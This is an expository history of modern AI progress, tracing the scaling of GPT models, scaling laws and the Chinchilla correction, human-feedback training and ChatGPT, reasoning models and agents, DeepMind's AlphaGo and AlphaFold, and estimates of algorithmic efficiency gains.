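The idea for the next model came from a side experiment. OpenAI tested GPT on film reviews without fine-tuning it, by adding the word "very" after each review and checking whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was right about 80 per cent of the time. Results on several such tasks improved steadily as GPT got better at predicting text. OpenAI concluded that there was plenty of room to improve with more compute and data.

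GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls it a "direct scale-up" of GPT. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on more than ten times as much text, from 8 million web pages. This time OpenAI tested the model without fine-tuning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63.2 per cent, against a previous record of 59.2. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions, though far less well than specialised systems. The announcement, whose authors included Sutskever and Dario Amodei, predicted further gains from more compute and data, and listed writing assistants and better dialogue agents among the likely uses.

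### From a trend to a budget

"More compute and data" is not yet a plan, because it does not tell anyone how much to buy or what they will get for it. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already begun to fill that gap. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, using about 50 years' worth of graphics chip time. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error followed a *power law*:

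error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant and b measures how quickly the error falls. For LSTM language models b was 0.0656. Doubling the text therefore cuts the error by about 4 per cent, since 2^(−0.0656) is 0.956, and halving the error takes nearly 40,000 times as much text. For image recognition b was 0.309, so halving the error takes about nine times as many images.

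The network's design affected a but hardly changed b. LSTMs with two layers, LSTMs with four and a quite different recurrent network all improved at almost the same rate. A better design therefore lowered the error at every amount of data, but didn't make it fall much faster as data was added. None of these language models used the transformer, so the smooth trend did not depend on it.

Hestness and colleagues thought that better designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas people had more control over data and compute. This is close to Usher's view that people can schedule skill but not insight. The curves made part of AI research a matter of skill, because a company could extrapolate a curve to estimate the computers it would need to reach a given accuracy.

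*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that such studies showed that a power law existed but could not predict the error of a particular model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied formulas that could. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the right next word a higher probability. (Strictly, the models predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.) When text is plentiful and training runs its full course, the loss depends on the number of weights, N:

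loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, as in GPT-2, and 1.60 for one with 175 billion. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.30), or 10 per cent, and a loss of 1.60 to 20 per cent. Making the model 117 times larger should therefore double the typical probability it gives to the right token.

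Details of the design mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. They also calculated that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

### GPT-3

OpenAI then risked a large investment on these results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and almost the same design as GPT-2. The researchers also trained seven smaller versions to see whether the trend held. The loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

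Some researchers had already argued that making models larger was reaching its limits, because doubling the size of a recent model had raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent, 8 points above the previous record. Its score rose to 86.4 per cent when the prompt began with a few solved examples.

This ability to learn a task from a few examples, without any change to the weights, attracted the most attention. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls it surprising and says it was mostly absent from GPT-2. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came just from using a larger model and more data.

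Brown and colleagues were less surprised, since they thought that learning from examples might improve with scale as smoothly as the loss did, and they had built GPT-3 partly to test this. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 had scored 4 per cent and GPT-3 scored 29.9 per cent. But they had no formula for predicting which tasks would improve or by how much. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

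Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning or goals learned from people.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). With ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). Researchers had been training models that were too large on too little text.

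| Model | Weights | Tokens of text | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the new rule, using the same amount of compute as it had for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the other models in the table on a wide range of tests. On a general knowledge exam, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it had a quarter as many weights.

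Their formula shows what had gone wrong:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. For Gopher these last two terms are about 0.05 and 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. For Chinchilla they are 0.08 and 0.16, a smaller total.

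Two features of Kaplan's experiments had caused the error. First, many of the models had fewer than 100 million weights, and the best balance changes slightly as models grow. Second, the step size normally shrinks over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. They judged short runs partway through this schedule, while the steps were still large, so those models looked worse than they would have on a schedule of the right length. As a result, the experiments overstated how much text was needed at small budgets and understated how quickly that amount grew as budgets rose.

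Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formulas to fail somewhere. The formulas contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, though the researchers thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. DeepMind used about two-thirds that many operations to train Gopher.

The corrected rule lets a laboratory choose a model's size and amount of training data with a short calculation. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens needs 6 × N × D operations. At 20 tokens per weight, that becomes 120 × N². Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives 69 billion weights, and 20 times that gives 1.4 trillion tokens, which match Chinchilla's dimensions. Someone who knows how many chips are available, and for how many months, can do this before training starts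 and put the answers into the formula to estimate the loss.

Laboratories soon deliberately broke the rule by training smaller models on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

These formulas are still fits to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local rules rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one kind of experiment to another. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why a language model's loss follows a power law at all. Mokyr's theory suggests that planning gets easier once people know why a method works. Scaling laws made planning possible without that knowledge, but at some risk. By the time of the Chinchilla correction, DeepMind and others had already spent large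 sums training models with the wrong balance of model size and training data.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

A model that continues text does not necessarily do what people ask. GPT-3 might follow a question with more questions, because many web pages list questions. The solution came from research on games and simulated robots.

*Reinforcement learning* is a kind of training in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices:

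chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. The program then practised with these scores as its reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Earlier researchers had used the same basic approach on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, wanted people to be able to communicate their real goals to AI systems, partly for safety.

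OpenAI researchers adapted the method to summarising text in 2019 and 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they used PPO to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

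The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time when both had 175 billion weights. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues considered the approach promising but warned that the model still made simple mistakes.

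OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT combined a successor of GPT-3 with InstructGPT's training method, and added example conversations to the training data and a simple web page for chatting. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and people at OpenAI later said its popularity had surprised them.

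The 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the transformer under 2017 and human feedback and chatbots under 2022, and says most of the time in between was spent scaling up. That is a fair account of how compute was used, but it leaves out the five years in which human-feedback training progressed from simulated backflips to summarizing text to following instructions. Scaling also doesn't explain why people preferred a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3 itself, which was because of how OpenAI had trained the smaller model.

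### Reasoning models

Reasoning models began with *chain-of-thought prompting*, a technique published in 2022 that needed no training. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes how large models got better at mathematics and other reasoning problems when the examples in a prompt included intermediate steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also helped. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more calculation and keep track of partial results.

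In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American secondary school students, it solved 74 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. It expected both improvements to continue, so companies had two more trends to use when planning their budgets.

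OpenAI published few details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version, DeepSeek-R1, and released the weights. In one experiment DeepSeek gave an existing language model problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The model's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its chains of thought also grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check its own steps, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on examples of this.

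Like AlexNet, the reasoning models combined a modest change in design with a large jump on a benchmark. They were still transformers that predicted tokens, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning procedure was a variant of PPO. The new element was an automatic check on the answers, much like the score in a video game, which replaced human preferences.

### Agents

An *agent* here is a language model working in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program or click a link. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action.

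In January 2025, OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The model behind Operator completed 38 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. The previous best was 22 per cent, and people completed about 72 per cent. In February, OpenAI released an agent that writes research reports, which it had trained with the reinforcement learning methods behind o1, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, an agent for programming.

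Operator returned to an idea from OpenAI's early years. Universe, released in 2016, was a set of test environments for training programs to use games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Those programs had to learn nearly everything by trial and error, including what a button was for, while the agents of 2025 started with a model that could already read its label.

By December 2026 agents could often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They are still close relatives of the earlier chatbots. Astral Codex Ten draws the history as a family tree, in which a 2026 model such as Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent common ancestor with all other chatbots. (Some researchers think this whole branch is a dead end.)

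### Whether scaling was a plan

The case for calling scaling a grand plan rests on predictions its supporters made before the results came in. In a 2014 talk on his translation system, Sutskever said that a very large network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. OpenAI predicted gains from more compute and data when it announced GPT, and again when it announced GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues, whose project Amodei guided throughout, expected that "larger models will continue to perform better". Sutskever and Amodei both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, published four months later. One participant in the 2021 workshop compared such models to large particle accelerators, which also need many specialists working together.

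However, Apollo's planners knew what their spacecraft would do, while the scaling laws forecast only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared improvement in the loss to economic growth, which rises smoothly without showing which inventions are behind it. They thought this smooth improvement might likewise hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Nobody used a formula to predict GPT-3's arithmetic or o1's exam results. Human feedback and reasoning each began as a separate line of research, rather than as a stage of a scaling programme.

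The researchers usually had a good idea of the next step and sometimes of the one after that. In 2019, OpenAI listed dialogue agents as a likely use of language models, and the GPT-3 paper suggested human feedback and reinforcement learning two years before ChatGPT.

The timing is also evidence against a grand plan. OpenAI's 2016 goals do not mention scaling up a language model, and it firmly committed to doing so only after the surprise of 2017 and the success of GPT. This fits well with Arthur's view that focused effort becomes effective once the principle behind an invention is known. From about 2020, the laboratories were mostly developing a known principle.

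Scaling is almost the reverse of a directed project such as the atomic bomb programme, which had a fixed target and changed its methods. OpenAI kept the same method and found out from each model what it was good for. Each large training run still needed detailed planning. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, they could not afford to train the model again.

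Lenat had also relied on scale. Cyc grew from a million statements to thirty million, but he had no curve from which to predict how much the next million would improve it.

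## AlphaGo and AlphaFold: projects with a target set in advance

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind chose the target first on its two most famous projects, and it replaced large parts of the method as results came in. The goal of AlphaGo was to beat the best human players of the board game Go, and the goal of the later AlphaFold was to predict the shapes of proteins. These projects are the strongest evidence within deep learning that top-down direction can work.

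Planning a project can mean fixing a target or fixing a method, and the two carry different risks. Japan's Fifth Generation project committed to one method, logic programming, for ten years, whereas the AlphaGo team discarded much of its original method within two years.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. To examine every line of play, a program would have to search roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, games. Chess programs look a few moves ahead and then score the position with a formula that experts have refined, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

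From 2006, Go programs got around this with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays the game to the end many times from a given position, using fast, rough moves. It counts how often each side wins and runs more of these playouts for the moves that are doing well. By 2015 the best such programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind added two deep networks. The *policy network* looks at the board and gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of them. The *value network* looks at the board and estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to go as deep. AlphaGo repeats four steps thousands of times:

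1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest Q + u, then does the same in the next position, and so on. Q is the average result of that move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a new position, the policy network supplies P for each legal move there.
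3. It judges the new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast playout.
4. It uses this judgement to update Q and N for every move on the path.

Suppose move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and nine visits, and move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and one visit. If u is exactly P / (1 + N), then Q + u is 0.54 for A and 0.60 for B, so the search tries B. If that visit returns −0.15, B's Q drops to 0.15 and its Q + u to 0.25, and the search goes back to A. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

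### Old parts and a new combination

The policy network was a convolutional network, which treated the board as a picture. In 2008, Sutskever and Vinod Nair had trained such a network to imitate Go experts. The technique of stopping a playout early and estimating its result came from backgammon and Scrabble programs.

DeepMind trained its policy network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best earlier network. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves from the games it had won. Without any search, this second network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good open-source program, compared with 11 per cent for the best earlier network.

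The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which brought both errors to about 0.23. The search worked better with the policy network that only imitated humans than with the stronger one trained by self-play, which someone planning in advance would probably have chosen. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

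"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" reports AlphaGo's Elo rating with some of its parts removed. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

| Version, on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No playouts | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program tested | 1,929 |
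| Value network as the only addition to the search | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Playouts as the only addition to the search | 1,457 |

AlphaGo needed at least two of its three components to beat Crazy Stone, and any two were enough. A team that tested each component separately, by adding it to a bare search, would have failed to beat the best existing program all three times.

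### From Fan Hui to AlphaZero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

DeepMind then simplified the program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares four versions. The TPUs in the table are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

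| Version | Chips used in play | Learned from human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 graphics chips | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero starts with random moves. A single network gives both the move probabilities, p, and the expected result, v, and there are no playouts. The program plays itself, using tree search for every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, so training pushes the network towards the search's choices, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Training lowers this quantity:

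loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The first term is smaller when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is smaller when its move probabilities are close to π. The last term penalizes large values of the weights θ.

After three days and 4.9 million games, Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

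DeepMind worked in stages towards AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. For the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind had already retrained AlphaGo's value network several times on games the program played against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning method and network design as Zero, but was first trained on human games and kept some hand-designed board features.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited most of Zero's strength to the new learning algorithm. The experiments suggest that the network design also contributed a lot. Residual connections, which He and colleagues had developed for image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. DeepMind trained the networks it compared on the same games, so the learning algorithm cannot explain these gains.

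AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017), applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of a Go board and used nearly the same settings for all three games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and used 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games.

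### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

DeepMind said people had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a Go professional. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that he thought the suddenness of AlphaGo's success was exaggerated. The forecast that computers were ten years from beating top Go players came from only a few people, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. Other groups were also adding neural networks to their programs. One or two people at Facebook had built a program that climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months, while DeepMind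 had 15 to 20 people and far more hardware.

AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone depended heavily on hardware. With one graphics chip, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, about 250 points or roughly one amateur rank higher. With 176 chips, it was more than five ranks ahead. Brundage fairly concluded that nobody could tell how much better AlphaGo was on equal hardware. But the hardware advantage was not entirely separate from AlphaGo's advance. Crazy Stone had no neural network to run on graphics chips, so being able to use them was part of what AlphaGo improved.

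The later versions of AlphaGo are better evidence of a break from the trend than the 2015 program, which was perhaps a few years ahead of it. Go programs had previously gained about one amateur rank a year. AlphaGo Zero rated 2,041 points above the version that beat Fan Hui two years earlier, or almost nine ranks at DeepMind's figure of 230 points each, and it used much less hardware in play. Ratings based largely on games between related programs may exaggerate such gaps. The older trend is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites the Go programmer David Fotland's warning that the early data are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, computer Go was well ahead of its trend by 2017.

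### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, so biologists had long wanted to calculate it from the amino acid sequence.

Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and these differences give clues to its folded shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because the two still have to fit together. If position 20 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one in some species, and the charges are swapped in others, the two positions are probably close. A program can look for such pairs by lining up many related sequences in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*.

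Researchers first used neural networks to predict whether each pair of amino acids in a protein touches. They then began predicting the distance between the two, which gives much more information about the protein's shape. Three groups did this with deep residual networks in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, and DeepMind's AlphaFold did best. Its network had 220 residual blocks and learned from about 29,000 known structures. For each pair, it estimated the probability that the distance fell within each of many ranges. A separate procedure then gradually adjusted the chain's angles until the protein's shape agreed with the predictions.

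All three groups were competing in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and each group has three weeks to return its predictions. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relation to any known structure. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If those percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 97, the score is 78.

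CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how far each result lies above or below the average for that protein.

| Contest and measure | AlphaFold | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| CASP13 (2018), free modelling, total z-score | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| CASP13, free modelling and borderline cases, total z-score | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| CASP14 (2020), total z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| CASP14, hardest proteins, GDT_TS | Usually above 80 | Below 60 |

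The first AlphaFold was a strong version of what other laboratories were doing, and they beat it on some proteins. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* recounts that DeepMind began with the conventional approach of assembling a structure from fragments, then found that adjusting the whole chain gave similar results. Removing single terms from the formula that guided the adjustment made only a slight difference. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* reports that DeepMind credited its accurate predictions to a combination of factors, including the network's depth, the amount of training data and the detail in the predicted distances.

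DeepMind replaced most of the first AlphaFold's design for 2020. In AlphaFold 2, a network based on attention identifies which amino acids are related by evolution or by position, and a second network moves them into place. The program then feeds its output back in and repeats the process three times, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes. Attention suits the problem because amino acids at opposite ends of a chain can be neighbours in the folded protein. The first AlphaFold had compared two stretches of 64 amino acids at a time.

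AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. The groups competed under code numbers, and *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recalls that the assessor Nick Grishin thought either group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, was close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Other groups had also improved a great deal since 2018, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes, but z-scores don't show this because they measure each group only against its rivals. AlphaFold 2 was a jump in performance and a bigger change in design than the first version. Its main new component, attention, had been developed six years earlier for machine translation.

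### What direction could and could not settle

Managers could set the target, team, budget and test before anyone knew which program would work. Sometimes they could also choose the next experiment in advance. Early in 2016, for example, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the team intended to try training AlphaGo on self-play alone. But nobody could know beforehand that human games would be unnecessary, or that one network would work better than two.

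Much of the work inside these projects therefore looked like small-step progress. While training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best one so far. It used the new version to generate practice games only if that version won more than 55 per cent of the test games. The team later found it could drop this test as well, and AlphaZero kept updating a single network.

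Three conditions made the targets reachable. Both problems had a clear score, so the researchers could tell within days whether a change had helped, and outsiders could check the final result. Both also had large collections of examples, and most of the necessary parts had already worked somewhere else. DARPA's managers had none of these advantages when they asked for a general expert system in the 1980s. OpenAI gave up on its household robot, another fixed target that lacked a simple score and a ready supply of examples.

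People with other aims had created these conditions. Amateurs played the games on KGS for fun. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) notes that AlphaFold built on decades of laboratory work on protein structures and on statistical methods that had developed gradually. CASP had been running for 24 years when DeepMind entered. Direction was still valuable, since the academic groups had the same public data and entered the same contest but finished far behind in 2020. It is hard to say how much of that lead came from having a fixed target, because DeepMind also had more money and computing power than a university laboratory.

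### Games and general intelligence

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence, a larger target than Go. They expected work on games to lead towards it, because a program can practise a game without limit and be scored exactly, and a program that mastered many games would need general methods of learning.

AlphaZero took that idea far, but only in games whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly. Assistants that can hold a conversation or write software came from predicting text, which DeepMind's work on Go did not involve. In 2017 Silver and Hassabis had named protein folding as a problem that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might solve, but AlphaFold used neither self-play nor tree search. It learned from solved examples, as AlexNet had. AlphaFold was connected to earlier projects more by people than by technique. *Highly accurate protein structure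 prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists Silver and Hassabis as authors, along with Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on the 2014 translation system.

The expectation about games turned out to be partly right. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn from automatically checked answers, much as AlphaZero learned from games with a definite winner. But they first had to learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero became stronger by doing without human examples.

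## How large the steps were: measurements of efficiency gains

DeepMind measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing that part and seeing how far the program's Elo rating fell. Language models have no common rating that goes back to 2012, so researchers usually measure the size of an individual advance by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

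If method A needs compute C to reach some result and method B needs only C/f, the *compute-equivalent gain* of B over A is f. A change that halves the operations needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2, the same as doubling the compute budget. This measure lets us compare a new network design or a better training procedure with buying more chips. It doesn't capture advances that make a model more useful without improving its predictions, such as training on human feedback, or software that saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

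Efficiency gains multiply, so each one's share of the total saving depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 units of compute, and one change reduces that tenfold and another twofold. Together they bring it down to 50. If the tenfold change comes first, the twofold change accounts for only 50 of the 950 units saved, or 5 per cent. If the twofold change comes first, it accounts for 500, or 53 per cent. Researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the gains, which add up to the logarithm of the total gain. The twofold change then gets a share of ln 2 / ln 20, or 23 per cent, in either order.

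### Estimates from 44 to 22,000

In an early measurement from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this result and several related ones. In one of these, Karpathy updated the training methods of LeCun's 1989 digit reader but kept the network at its original size, and the error rate fell by 60 per cent.

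In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how much algorithms, compute and data had each contributed to progress in image recognition. They fitted a formula to the results of many models and divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the progress to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data. On their estimate, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months.

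Ho and colleagues, who included both of them, then did the same for language. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula like the Chinchilla one. They added the assumption that each of a model's N weights counts for more as the years pass:

effective N = N × e^(a × years since the starting date)

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period studied, that comes to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Even so, the paper found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

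The figure of 22,000 may be much too high. The formula assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient on any given date, which Parker Whitfill pointed out is false. If the laboratories with the best methods also tend to run the largest models, the formula can't properly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models. In a 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

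### Undoing the changes one at a time

Statistics on published models cannot show which inventions produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

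| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | Basic training with one step size | 1.67 |
| Rotary position markers | Sine and cosine markers | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer rule for the units | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the step size | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

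None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and their combined effect was smaller than the table suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate the 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 3.55, but the measured total was 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

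They explain the shortfall with an analogy to a car. A Model T engine might work much worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Comparing the two engines in the modern car would therefore give the modern engine too much credit, and testing each of the other parts this way would repeat the mistake. The same caution applies to the ablations of AlexNet and the 2017 transformer, which also changed one thing at a time.

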